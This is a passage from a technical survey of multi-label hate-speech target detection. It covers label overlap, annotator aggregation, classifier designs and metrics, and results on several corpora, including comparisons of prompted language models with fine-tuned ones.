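The labels occur together less often than expected at least partly because the sample includes only hateful replies. Every hateful reply has at least one label, so a reply that doesn't attack women must attack someone else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts have label A, 100 have label B, and the labels are independent, so 10 posts have both and 810 have neither. If a researcher deletes the 810 posts without a label, 190 remain. The overlap expected if the labels were independent rises to 100 × 100 / 190 ≈ 53, but the actual overlap is still 10.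 This effect, called Berkson's paradox, makes the labels look strongly opposed even though they were unrelated in the full sample.

The benchmark based on all replies has the opposite fault. Only hateful replies can have labels, so when most of the sample is harmless, almost any two labels will occur together more often than chance predicts. The expected number also depends on how many harmless replies the researchers kept. If the corpus were ten times as large but contained the same hateful replies, the expected number of replies labelled for both women and appearance would fall from 42 to 4.

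The order of the pairs is more informative. The formula for the expected count divides by the same total for every pair, so changing the benchmark can't change which pairs would be most common by chance.

| Pair | Actual rank among 28 pairs | Rank expected by chance | Expected among hateful replies | Expected among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and appearance | 1 | 7 | 276 | 42 |
| Racism and class | 2 | 10 | 233 | 36 |
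| Politics and class | 3 | 18 | 135 | 21 |
| Racism and politics | 4 | 3 | 405 | 62 |

If targets were paired only by chance, the most common pair would be racism and appearance, which isn't among the actual top four. The first three pairs in the table all rank well above their expected place, with politics and class the furthest above. Racism and politics rank no higher than expected, so the frequency of the two labels is enough to explain why they often occur together.

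*BD-SHS* (Romim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) labels 24,156 hateful Bangla comments from Bangladeshi social media by who was attacked and by the type of attack. The target was clearly female in 5,443 comments, and 4,244 comments attacked someone for their gender. By chance, about 956 comments would have both labels. But 65% of the comments about a female target attacked her gender, which is about 3,540 comments, or 3.7 times the expected number. For male targets the share was only 3.5%. Counting only hateful comments makes an association harder to find, so the frequency of the two labels clearly doesn't fully explain the link between female targets and attacks on gender.

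### Combining annotators' answers

Some of the overlap in the Argentine corpus may exist only because of how the researchers combined annotators' answers. One annotator's vote was enough to label a hateful reply as attacking a characteristic. Suppose two annotators say a reply attacks women and the third says it attacks appearance. The reply gets both labels, although no annotator thought it attacked both characteristics. Under majority vote, it would get only the label for women.

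The table shows this case and two others, all invented. The last column gives *soft labels*. Each is the share of annotators who chose that label, rather than a yes or no.

| Answers of three annotators | One vote is enough | Majority vote | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| {women}, {women}, {appearance} | Women, appearance | Women | Women 0.67, appearance 0.33 |
| {women, appearance}, {women, appearance}, {women} | Women, appearance | Women, appearance | Women 1.00, appearance 0.67 |
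| {racism}, {class}, {politics} | Racism, class, politics | None | Racism 0.33, class 0.33, politics 0.33 |

Under the one-vote rule, a reply can count as having several targets simply because the annotators disagreed about which one it attacked, as in the first and third rows. Majority vote avoids this, but it leaves the third reply without a target, even though all three annotators found it hateful. It would probably also remove many class labels, since the Argentine annotators agreed least about class.

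Under the one-vote rule, 22% of hateful replies have two or more labels. The share under majority vote can't be higher and is probably much lower. Researchers can calculate the exact figure because piuba-bigdata, the account that publishes the corpus on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, also provides each annotator's answers.

For Measuring Hate Speech, Sachdeva and colleagues used both of the other methods. They trained their models on soft labels and used majority vote to test the models and count pairs of targets. With soft labels, a model learned to give 0.67 rather than 1 when two of three annotators saw a target. In training, they also weighted each comment by the square root of its number of annotators, because a share based on many annotators is more reliable than one based on three or four. A comment with 16 annotators counted twice as much as one with four.

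Soft labels preserve uncertainty that yes-or-no labels remove. Their sum is also a fair measure of overlap, because it equals the average number of labels each annotator chose. In the first row of the table, the sum is 1.0, which is correct for three people who each saw one target. But soft labels don't show who chose what. If one of two annotators ticks women and the other ticks appearance, both labels are 0.5, and they are also 0.5 if one annotator ticks both and the other ticks neither. Someone saw two targets only in the second case, so researchers need each annotator's separate answers to measure how often people see several attacks in one post.

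### Overlap in other datasets

In Measuring Hate Speech, the characteristics most often targeted together are race with national origin, and gender with sexual orientation. Gender and race also often occur together, but less often than those two pairs, even though they are the two most common characteristics in the corpus and would be the most common pair by chance alone. National origin is only the fifth most common of the eight characteristics. Sachdeva and colleagues think the two leading pairs are common because the topics within each pair overlap.

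Part of the overlap also depends on how a scheme divides characteristics into labels. An insult about Mexicans may concern both their ethnicity and their nationality, so it can get two labels in Measuring Hate Speech. The Argentine scheme combines race and national identity in one label, so the same insult would not count as overlap.

A single word, such as "non-white", can produce even more labels. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) reproduces a comment from Measuring Hate Speech arguing that women and non-white people are at a disadvantage in hiring. The comment has labels for six racial groups: Asian, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and Native American people and Pacific Islanders. It attacks none of them, but it can have these labels because the corpus uses the broad meaning of "target".

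Six labels form 15 pairs, so this comment adds as much to a table of pairs as 15 comments that are each about two groups. The distortion is probably greatest for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who have about a tenth as many labels as Black people in the data that Gupta and colleagues used. If many of those labels come from expressions such as "non-white", a high overlap with other groups would be very weak evidence of how people write about Native Americans in particular.

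According to Gupta and colleagues, earlier work on toxic language mostly assumed that each post targets at most one group. Some recent datasets still allow only one target per post. For *MuLTa-Telegram*, a dataset published in 2025, Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues had annotators label about 4,000 Italian and Polish messages from Telegram. If a hateful message attacked several groups, the annotators had to choose the identity that was "most harmed".

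The target counts therefore add up to the number of hateful messages, 411 in Italian and 249 in Polish, and the dataset can't show how often attacks overlap. The rule may also leave some targets uncounted. Only 26 hateful messages in Italian and six in Polish are labelled as targeting women, and these would not include a message about a Roma woman if the annotator thought it harmed her more as a Roma than as a woman.

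Annotators of MuLTa-Telegram could choose several groups when recording which ones a message *mentioned*, but a mentioned group is not necessarily a target. One Italian message criticises a hypocritical Christian who goes to church but would like to exterminate Muslims. It mentions two religious groups, but the annotators did not consider it hateful.

Romim and colleagues allowed each comment in the Bangla dataset to have several labels for who was attacked and several for the type of attack. The two kinds of labels have very different cardinalities (average number of labels per comment). The table compares the results with the other two datasets.

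| Dataset | Labels | Labels per hateful post |
|---|---|---|
| Argentine corpus | Eight characteristics | 1.25 |
| *BD-SHS*, who was attacked | Male, female, individual of unclear gender, group | 1.01 |
| *BD-SHS*, type of attack | Slander, religion, gender, call to violence | 1.24 |
| *MuLTa-Telegram* | Nine groups, "other" and "no target" | 1.00 (only one allowed) |

The figure of 1.01 is low because the labels for one person mostly exclude each other. Someone whose gender is clear is either male or female, and "individual" is for people whose gender is unclear. A comment usually needs two of these labels only if it also attacks a second person or a group. The types of attack combine much more easily, since a comment can insult someone's religion and also threaten them. Their cardinality is almost the same as the Argentine one, but this is a coincidence. Two of the four types, slander and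 calls to violence, describe what the writer does to people rather than the trait they are attacked for.

### How sampling changes the rates

The researchers looked for posts in places where they expected hate, so none of these rates is an estimate for a whole platform. Where they looked affects how often targets occur together in the data, as well as how often each occurs.

Pérez and colleagues selected articles using a list of expressions that includes the Spanish word for a fat woman, so an article was more likely to enter the corpus if readers had mocked a woman's weight beneath it. This may partly explain why women with appearance is the most common pair. The researchers sampled the replies to each article at random, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because readers of the same story often make similar jokes. The restriction to articles that mention the pandemic probably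 matters too, and may have made racism and political hatred more common than usual. Some readers blamed China for the virus, and the reader who likened Peronism to cancer was replying to a story about a new variant.

The selection of Telegram messages may have had the opposite effect. Leonardelli and colleagues chose about three quarters of their messages with 145 keywords, and a message qualified only if it contained at least two different keywords for the *same* group. A message with one word for migrants and one for women therefore did not qualify. Even if annotators had been free to choose several targets, the sample would probably have contained too few messages that attack two groups.

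Romim and colleagues selected comments by topic instead. They asked 20 students for controversial subjects and keywords, then collected comments on matching posts and videos about topics including sport, entertainment, crime, politics and religion. They also added comments from TikTok and "roasting" videos because these tended to be very toxic. Topic selection doesn't depend on particular slurs, but comments on a religious controversy will contain more attacks on religion, and more pairs of targets that include religion, than comments on a cricket match.

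A random sample would avoid these problems, but it would have to be very large. If 1% of posts are hateful and 22% of those attack two or more characteristics, annotators would have to read about 45,000 posts to find 100 with an overlap. If those 100 were spread over 28 pairs, most pairs would have only a few examples. It is more practical to combine a selected sample with a smaller random one, as Leonardelli and colleagues did for the last quarter of their messages, and to report the overlap for each part separately.

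### One target or two

Two labels on a post can mean that it attacks two separate targets or one person as a member of a group. For example, two Bangla comments each have one label for a person and one for a group. In the first, the writer insults a bearded man and says that the others should be beaten with shoes, so the targets are separate people. In the second, the writer threatens a single person and uses a slur for Hindus, attacking that person as a member of the group.

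Researchers call a target *intersectional* if people attack it for a combination of characteristics. The term goes back to a 1989 article in which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw criticised American discrimination law. One of her main examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors, which had laid off its most recently hired workers first. The company had not hired Black women until 1964, so they had little seniority. The court saw no sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women earlier, and the court did not let the plaintiffs combine their claims about sex and race. Crenshaw argued that Black women can suffer discrimination that affects neither white women nor Black men, and that courts will miss it if they consider one characteristic at a time.

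Abuse can target a combination of characteristics rather than each one separately. Some stereotypes are specifically about Black women and lose their meaning when applied to a white woman or a Black man. A rough test is to imagine the same insult aimed at someone who has only one of the characteristics. If it no longer works, the target is the combination, but if it still works, the post may contain two separate attacks.

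Flat labels, meaning a single list of yes-or-no answers, cannot record the result of this test. The two invented posts below get the same labels.

| Post | Race | Gender | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a stereotype about Black women | Yes | Yes | Black women |
| Insults Black people, then insults women | Yes | Yes | Black people and women |

More detailed labels don't solve the problem, because annotators would tick "Black" and "women" for both posts. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their data. It also affects the official statistics that the Council of Europe wants on combinations of grounds, because a count of posts with both labels would include posts that attack two separate groups.

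The pairs described above probably include both kinds, although a table of pairs counts them the same way. Most Argentine replies labelled for both women and appearance presumably mock one woman for her looks, so they have a single target. The comment about non-white people in hiring concerns several groups, each with its own label.

A hierarchy of labels can distinguish a stereotype about Black women from separate insults to Black people and to women if a category may belong to more than one broader category. "Black women" then belongs to both "Black people" and "women". An annotator gives the stereotype the narrow label, and the two broader labels follow automatically. A post with two separate insults gets only the broader labels. Sachdeva and colleagues cite a 2019 Portuguese dataset by Fortuna and colleagues as an example of a hierarchical scheme that can identify intersectional targets.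 It has 81 categories of hate speech for 5,668 tweets.

With that many categories, most can have only a few examples. Even if every Portuguese tweet were hateful and had one label, the categories would average just 70 tweets each. Designers also have to decide in advance which combinations to include. Eight characteristics form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and each characteristic contains several target groups, so nobody can include every combination. If annotators find a combination that has no category, they have to use the broader labels, and the distinction is lost again.

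Sachdeva and colleagues suggest asking annotators whether a post has one intersectional target or several targets. Annotators could, for example, list each target with its characteristics. A stereotype about Black women would have one entry, {Black, woman}, while a post that insults Black people and women separately would have two, {Black} and {woman}. This method can record combinations that nobody anticipated while keeping the list of characteristics short. But it is more work for annotators, who already disagree about single labels, and a list of varying length is harder for a classifier to predict than a fixed set of yes-or-no answers.

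## How a classifier predicts several targets at once

About a fifth of the hateful replies in the Argentine corpus attack people for more than one characteristic, so a classifier that assigns only one label per post will miss some of those attacks. The four main designs that allow several labels differ mostly in whether the prediction for one label can affect the prediction for another.

### Four designs

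In *binary relevance*, developers train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. For the class classifier, posts that attack people for their class are positive examples and all other posts are negative ones. A new post goes through every classifier and receives each label that gets a yes, so it can have more than one. But the classifiers work independently, so the class classifier can't use the racism classifier's result, even though racism and class often occur together in the Argentine corpus. Running many models also takes a lot of computing resources, as Bäumler and colleagues point out. The main advantage is that each classifier can have its own training data, such as one dataset about misogyny and another about Islamophobia.

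A *label powerset* treats every combination of labels as a separate class and picks one per post, so "racism and class" is a different answer from "racism" or "class". N labels have up to 2^N combinations, counting the one with no labels, so eight characteristics have up to 256. One 2016 Twitter dataset in the survey by Bäumler and colleagues does this with two labels, giving the answers "racism", "sexism", "both" and "neither". This design captures which labels go together, but most combinations have very few examples. If the 220 Argentine replies with three or more labels were spread evenly over the 56 possible groups of three, each group would have about four. A powerset also can't predict a combination that is missing from its training data.

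A *classifier chain* puts yes-or-no classifiers in a sequence. The first predicts racism from the text. The second predicts attacks on class from the text and the first prediction, the third also uses both earlier predictions, and so on. A chain can therefore learn that attacks on class are more likely when racism is present, and it needs only N classifiers instead of a separate class for each of the 2^N combinations of labels. However, an early mistake affects every later prediction, and the result depends on the order of the labels, which the developer has to choose.

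The fourth design is a single language model with one output per label. The model is usually a version of BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. BERT learns general patterns of language by guessing missing words in a large amount of text, and developers then *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on labelled posts. The labels share all the model's layers except the last step, which is separate for each label. What the model learns about insults from thousands of racist posts can therefore help it recognise the rarer attacks on class. Pérez and colleagues also point out that their shared model has about 100 million parameters, while separate models for its nine outputs would have had about a billion in total. But the outputs still don't depend on each other directly, so the model can predict a combination that makes no sense.

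Bäumler and colleagues surveyed 24 papers on models. Of these, 18 use one model to predict all labels directly, 7 use binary relevance and 4 use a powerset. Some try more than one design. The survey lists no classifier chains.

The designs can disagree even when their probabilities are perfect. Suppose a post certainly attacks people for exactly one characteristic, but its wording leaves open which one, with probabilities of 40% for racism, 35% for class and 25% for politics. Every yes-or-no decision needs a probability of at least 50%, so all three decisions are "no".

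| Design | Predicted labels |
|---|---|
| Binary relevance | None |
| Label powerset | Racism |
| Chain starting with racism, then class | Class |
| Chain starting with class, then racism | Racism |
| Shared model with one output per label | None |

The first chain gives racism a probability of 40% and rejects it. With racism ruled out, the probability of class rises to 0.35/0.60 = 58%, so the chain predicts class. Binary relevance and the shared model predict no target, although the post certainly has one.

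### From text to labels

The invented post from the first section, about poor families of one ethnic group not wanting to work, has the correct labels (1, 1, 0) for race, class and gender. A shared model splits the text into words and parts of words, passes them through its layers and produces a list of numbers that represents the whole post. For each label, a final step turns this list into one raw score z, which can be any number. The sigmoid function then turns the raw score into a probability between 0 and 1:

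p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

During training, the model also needs a measure of how wrong it is. For one label with the correct answer y (1 or 0) and the predicted probability p, this is the *binary cross-entropy*:

loss = −y log(p) − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

If the label applies, only the first part counts, and the loss grows as p approaches 0. The loss for the post is the sum of the losses for all labels. The scores below are invented.

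| Label | Raw score | Probability | Correct answer | Loss | Label applied at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Class | −0.41 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 | No |
| Gender | −2.94 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | No |

The total loss is 1.19, and most of it comes from class. Training changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this with the next posts.

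A model that has to choose one category normally uses a different function, softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the same raw scores, softmax would give race 0.85, class 0.14 and gender 0.01. Two labels can never both exceed 0.5 under softmax, so it is unsuitable for posts with several targets.

The sigmoid avoids that problem, but the model still drops the class label here because 0.40 is below the threshold. This happens often with rare labels, even though the predicted probability may be correct. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 training posts, and annotators gave 40 of them the class label. The average loss on these posts is lowest when the model outputs 0.40 for each. At a threshold of 0.5, it then misses all 40 attacks. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would catch them all but also wrongly label the other 60 posts.

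Whether that is an improvement depends on how the labels will be used, but 0.5 is rarely the best threshold for F1. If a model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that gives a label its highest F1 is half of that F1. A label whose highest possible F1 is 0.5 therefore needs a threshold of about 0.25. Developers can set a separate threshold for each label using posts they kept out of training, though a rare label may appear in too few of those posts to set its threshold reliably.

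Sachdeva and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every label, and their model missed true targets more often than it added false ones, especially for national origin and political ideology.

### Hate first or everything at once

In a hate-first pipeline, one classifier labels each post as hateful or not, and a second predicts the targets of the flagged posts. In joint prediction, a single model predicts targets directly from the text, and a post with no predicted target counts as not hateful.

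The pipeline makes the second step easier by removing most harmless posts. Attacks on class make up 1.4% of all replies in the Argentine corpus but 9.4% of the hateful ones, so training only on hateful replies gives the model a much less imbalanced sample. A pipeline also takes little compute, because most posts never reach the second step.

But the second step can't recover a post that the first one missed. The best hate detector in the study by Pérez and colleagues found 65.3% of the hateful replies. If a second model found 80% of the attacks on class among the replies it received, the pipeline would find about 52% of all attacks on class, assuming that the first step misses them as often as other attacks. A target classifier trained only on hateful posts will also probably name a target for any harmless post that the first step wrongly flags.

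Joint prediction avoids these handovers, but it can leave a post without a label when hate is very likely but no single target is, as in the example with racism, class and politics. Developers can add an output for hate in general, but they then need a rule for contradictory results, such as when the model labels a post hateful but assigns it no target.

Published scores for the second step often leave out errors from the first. *ParsHate* tests target prediction only on Persian tweets that annotators have already found hateful. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), another Persian benchmark, starts with a triage step that separates hate speech from offensive, dangerous and harmless posts. It then tests every model on the later steps, including target prediction, using the same set of posts already known to be harmful. This makes models easier to compare, but a platform running the full pipeline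 would get worse results.

All of this applies to the narrow meaning of "target". Under the broad meaning, a hate-first pipeline would discard the supportive and neutral posts that researchers want to keep, so target detection and hate speech detection have to run in parallel.

### Scoring a whole set of labels

A prediction can be partly right when a post has several labels, and researchers count partial success in different ways.

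*Hamming loss* is the share of wrong yes-or-no decisions over all posts and labels. If a model makes 6 wrong decisions on 100 posts with three labels each, the loss is 6/300 = 2%. Lower is better. *Exact match*, also called subset accuracy, is the share of posts for which every label is right, so finding one of two targets counts as a complete failure. *Micro F1* adds up the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) for all labels and then calculates a single F1:

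micro F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A common label therefore dominates micro F1, while macro F1, the plain average over the labels, gives every label the same weight.

Suppose that among 100 posts, 30 attack people for their race, four for their class and two for a disability. Models A and B both find all 30 attacks on race without a false alarm. Model A never predicts the other two labels. Model B finds three of the four attacks on class, with four false alarms, and one of the two attacks on disability, with two false alarms. Neither model makes more than one error on any post.

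| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming loss (lower is better) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Exact match | 94% | 92% |
| Micro F1 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Macro F1 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Model A is useless for finding attacks on class or disability, yet it has the best score on every measure except macro F1. Hamming loss makes it look better than it is because almost all decisions about rare labels are correct "no" answers. In the Argentine corpus, a program that never predicted any characteristic would have a Hamming loss of 2.4% for the eight characteristics and an exact match of 85%.

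Hamming loss also favors predicting no target when a model is unsure. For the post whose one correct label is either racism, class or politics, predicting nothing always results in one wrong decision. Predicting racism results in none if it is correct and two if it is not, which averages 1.2 when racism has a 40% chance of being correct.

Which model scores best can depend on the measure. *AraTar* (Alghamdi, Benkhedda and colleagues, 2024) compared five models on 17 targets of hate in Arabic tweets. About 10% of the hateful tweets had more than one target. The two best models were a smaller and a larger version of AraBERT, a BERT model trained on Arabic.

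| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT, base | 85.0 | 73.2 | 77.5 |
| AraBERT, large | 86.1 | 69.6 | 72.6 |

The larger model is ahead only on micro F1. It never correctly identified an attack on Americans, while the smaller one sometimes did. All five models scored zero on a catch-all category for gender hatred. Such failures barely affect micro F1, but each one lowers macro F1 by several points.

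Bäumler and colleagues recommend reporting at least micro and macro F1. The score for each label is even more useful to a reader who cares about rare targets.

### Adding the news item

Two studies from 2022 show what fine-tuned models could do shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

Pérez and colleagues used BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, with the design described above and nine outputs, one for each of the eight characteristics and one for calls to action. Before fine-tuning it, they continued its general training on about five million unlabelled replies to news outlets, which raised its scores by two to three points. They set aside all the replies to 248 articles for testing, so the model couldn't benefit from having already seen the same story, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

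The experiment tested whether the model needs the context of a reply. The model received either the reply alone, the reply with the outlet's tweet, or the reply with the tweet and the full article.

| Input | Macro F1, all nine outputs | Macro F1, eight characteristics only | F1 for hateful or not (separate model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply alone | 55.1 | 53.8 | 65.5 |
| Reply and tweet | 61.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
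| Reply, tweet and article | 59.8 | 58.8 | 68.1 |

The paper's macro F1 includes calls to action, which are easier to detect than most of the characteristics. Without them, the scores are about a point lower, but the gain from the tweet is 6.6 points instead of 6.2.

Context helps more with naming the target than with detecting hate, probably because a short reply often doesn't say whom it is about. In one reply, a reader hoped that someone would get psychiatric help. The models classified this as an attack on LGBTI people only when they were also given the headline, which said that an actor had come out as transgender. Context can also prevent false alarms. The model wrongly labelled the reply calling teachers bums, which annotators had not found hateful, as class hatred until it was given the headline about their union.

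The full article helped less than the tweet. Pérez and colleagues suggest that many people comment after reading only the headline, so the article would add little except more text to process.

The gain from context may be somewhat inflated, because the annotators had seen the context, so the model without it had to reproduce judgments based on information it didn't have. The researchers acknowledge that a fairer comparison would also need labels from annotators who saw only the replies.

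Even the best version missed a lot. Its average recall over the nine outputs was 55%, and its average precision was 70%.

### Moving to another platform

Sachdeva and colleagues trained a larger English model, RoBERTa-Large, to predict the eight characteristics in Measuring Hate Speech. They divided the comments into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. F1 was between 0.70 and 0.85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion, and lower for the rarer characteristics.

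They then tested the model on HateCheck and on the 7,801 Gab posts with a target label.

| Characteristic | F1 on HateCheck | F1 on Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.974 | 0.780 |
| Disability | 0.957 | 0.237 |
| Gender | 0.954 | 0.636 |
| National origin | 0.941 | 0.402 |
| Religion | 0.935 | 0.773 |
| Race | 0.926 | 0.622 |
| Politics | Not labelled | 0.557 |

HateCheck is an easy test for this task because its artificial sentences usually name the group outright. The high scores therefore mainly show that the model recognizes common names for groups. People on Gab use nicknames, allusions and slang, and some of Gab's categories differ from the model's. For example, Sachdeva and colleagues matched "disability" to Gab's label for mental or physical health status, which may include insults that their model had not learned to connect with disability.

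The fall for disability is easy to overlook in the accuracy, which is still 97.2% on Gab, but a program that never predicted disability would reach 96.9%. Together with the F1 of 0.237, these figures imply that about 240 posts had the label and that the model found only about 34 of them, with few false alarms.

A lower threshold would probably have helped. Sachdeva and colleagues report the *ROC AUC*, which is the probability that the model scores a random post with the label higher than a random post without it. For disability on Gab it is 0.857, while guessing would give 0.5. So the model often ranked the right posts higher but seldom scored them above the threshold of 0.5. Anyone moving a target detector to a new platform should label some posts from that platform and choose new thresholds, which takes far less work than training a new model.

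### Posts with two targets

Sachdeva and colleagues also evaluated the model on each pair of characteristics separately, using the comments that either the annotators or the model had given both labels. These include comments where the model missed a target and comments where it wrongly added one. They then averaged the F1 scores of the two labels, giving more weight to the more common one.

The scores ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. The number of examples explains part of the difference. The model scored well on gender with race, which is a common pair, and badly on age with disability and age with politics, which are rare. But it scored best on unrelated pairs such as age and sexual orientation, despite having few examples of them. The model is less likely to confuse two topics that have little in common.

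The model did markedly worse on comments targeting both national origin and politics than the number of such examples would suggest. The two topics are easy to confuse, since a comment about immigration may be about migrants, a party's policy or both. The weakness may also have little to do with the combination. These were the two labels the model was most likely to miss, so it would do badly on the pair even if neither label made the other harder to find. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how often the model finds national origin in comments with and without a political target.

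An average F1 also doesn't show how often the model gets both targets right. If two labels are equally common and a model always finds the first but never the second, its average is 0.5, although it has not fully labelled any post that has both. Exact match on those posts would show this failure.

### Prompted language models

Large language models such as GPT can name targets without fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt that describes the labels and may add a few examples, and the model generates its answer as text. Bäumler and colleagues found no use of this method in the 24 papers they surveyed, but they considered it promising because the definitions can go directly into the prompt.

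*Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish* (Pérez, Miguel and Cotik, 2024) compared three prompted language models with a fine-tuned BETO on part of the Argentine corpus. The comparison covered four of the eight characteristics (women, LGBTI people, racism and class) and used 5,670 test replies, 479 of which attacked at least one of the four. The prompt gave a definition of hate speech, the four characteristics and 12 worked examples. The language models had to explain their reasoning and then answer with one or more characteristics, or "nothing".

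| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETO, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | 61.2 | 47.8 |
| Mixtral | 25.1 | 83.8 | 38.6 |
| Aya | 11.9 | 93.0 | 21.2 |

The prompted models found more of the attacks but raised far more false alarms. The differences between models are more trustworthy than the absolute scores, because the averages seem to include something besides the four characteristics. In another comparison in the paper, BETO's F1 scores for the four characteristics average 53.4, but its macro F1 is given as 61.4.

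GPT-3.5 scored higher than BETO on attacks against LGBTI people, with an F1 of 49.9 compared with 45.7. These attacks often rely on irony or allusion instead of slurs, and a large model's wider knowledge probably helps with them. Pérez and colleagues suggest that safety training may make language models too sensitive to anything that looks hateful. They also question whether a single majority label is a fair standard.

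Some errors came from mistaking a mention of a group for an attack on it. One reader made a crude sexual joke about a British woman who had stayed in Peru for love. The researchers considered the joke sexist, but GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both classified it as racist, apparently because it mentioned a Peruvian. Both models also classified as racist another reader's sarcastic remark that millionaire squatters would not be evicted as the Mapuches were.

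The study gives little evidence of how well the models name several targets at once. The label totals imply that only about 45 of the 479 hateful replies had more than one of the four targets, and the study doesn't score those replies separately. High overall scores wouldn't show this ability either, because a model that named one correct target and no others for every hateful reply in the full Argentine corpus would still have a micro F1 of 0.89.

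Newer studies use much stronger models. *ParsHate* evaluates GPT-5 and a fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on seven target categories, allowing several per tweet. Politics accounts for about 76% of its hateful tweets, so a program that always predicted "politics" would have an F1 of about 0.87 on that category but a macro F1 of about 0.12. On the separate task of detecting hate, GPT-5 without any examples performed roughly as well as an earlier specialised system, with an F1 of 59.9 against 57.9 on tweets from 2013 and 56.4 against 57.3 on tweets from 2014. GPT-5 still had higher recall and lower precision, but the large gap found in the 2024 study had disappeared.

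In *From Triage to Impact*, proprietary models did best at triage, and among open models, versions that reason before answering had better recall. The benchmark also tests whether models can name the tactics in a harmful post, such as dehumanisation or calls for exclusion. A post can use several tactics at once, and most models named at least one correctly. Finding one correct label is much easier than finding all of them, for targets as well as tactics.

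The wording of a prompt also determines which meaning of "target" a model uses. The Argentine prompt let the model name a target only if the reply was hateful. *Rating the Raters* (2026) instead uses almost the same broad question as Measuring Hate Speech and tells the model that the comment may not be hateful. Users can switch between the two meanings by rewriting a sentence, whereas a fine-tuned model would need new labels. But a prompted model that returns only a list of labels gives no probabilities, so users can't move a threshold to balance false alarms against missed targets.

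### Marking the words that name the target

Some models also mark the words in a post that refer to its target. A moderator can then use the marked words to check the prediction quickly and to distinguish two targets in the same post.

Buyukdemirci, Kucukkaya and colleagues (2024), in *JL-Hate*, trained one model for both tasks on 765 English tweets and another on 765 Turkish ones. One output labels the whole tweet as neutral, offensive or hateful. Another labels each word as part of the target, part of the abuse itself or neither, with separate labels for hateful and offensive content. The total loss combines the two tasks:

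loss = 0.1 × tweet loss + 0.9 × word loss

The researchers chose these weights by experiment. The word task probably needs the greater weight because most words have no label, so a model can score quite well without marking any.

F1 for identifying the words that name a target of hate was only 21.0 in English and 32.5 in Turkish, compared with about 41 in both languages for the targets of merely offensive tweets. The task is hard, but there were also very few examples. Just 45 English and 53 Turkish hateful tweets had marked target words, so each of the ten test rounds contained about five. The standard deviation of the English score across rounds was 26.0, larger than the score itself.

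Language models can produce the same kind of output from a prompt. *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* (2025) describes a system for Chinese posts in which the model lists every person, group or thing that a post comments on. Each entry contains the words for the object, the claim about it, the target group and whether the claim is hateful. This output is similar to the list of targets described in the previous section, which could separate intersectional attacks from multiple ones.

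Marking words doesn't remove the need for target labels. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) treats identifying the target group and marking the toxic words as separate tasks, and someone still has to decide which group a phrase like "those people" refers to. Sometimes there is nothing to mark, as in the Argentine reply telling protesters to get to work. *SPAR-Hate* (2026) prompts language models to judge posts from several perspectives, including a victim's and a moderator's. To handle posts like this one, it gives the model a hint about the target, which the model may use only when the passage it is judging has no subject of its own.

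## Why some targets are detected less well than others

Pérez and colleagues trained one model to predict all eight characteristics in the Argentine corpus. Given the news outlet's tweet as context, the model had an F1 of 76.6 for attacks on people's appearance but only 42.1 for attacks on women. Such a gap could have four causes. The training data may contain too few examples of a target, or annotators may have disagreed about the labels. The attacks may be implicit or make sense only in context. Attacks on one group may also use such different language that a model learns little about them from attacks on other groups.

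A shortage of examples explains some of the low scores, but not all of them. The corpus has more than twice as many attacks on women as on disabled people, yet the model scores 19 points lower on the attacks on women.

### The eight characteristics in the Argentine corpus

| Characteristic | Hateful replies | Alpha | F1, reply alone | F1, reply and tweet | F1 expected from rarity | What best explains the score |
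|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 1,803 | 0.735 | 74.2 | 76.6 | 68 | Explicit words, consistent labels |
| Racism | 2,469 | 0.608 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 72 | Most examples |
| Criminals | 1,642 | 0.618 | 52.9 | 69.9 | 67 | Need for context |
| Politics | 1,428 | 0.509 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 65 | Disputed labels |
| Disability | 580 | 0.596 | 58.2 | 60.9 | 49 | Few examples |
| Class | 823 | 0.404 | 43.3 | 51.1 | 56 | Disputed labels, need for context |
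| LGBTI | 818 | 0.555 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 56 | Need for context, implicit attacks |
| Women | 1,332 | 0.531 | 38.9 | 42.1 | 64 | Implicit attacks |

F1 is lower for rarer labels even when error rates are the same. To show how much of each gap this explains, the "expected" column gives the F1 the model would have if its error rates for every characteristic were the same as for racism. Pérez and colleagues don't report those rates, so the calculation assumes that precision and recall for racism are both 72%. This means the model finds 72% of racist replies and wrongly labels 1.3% of the others as racist. With the same error rates, its F1 for disability would be 49, because 1% of replies attack disabled people.

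The actual F1 for disability is 60.9, which is lower than for racism but higher than rarity alone would predict, so the model is better at recognising these attacks than racist ones. For women, rarity would lower the score from 72 to 64, but the actual score is another 22 points lower. If precision for racism was higher than recall, most of the expected scores would rise by a few points, but the same characteristics would still score above or below what was expected.

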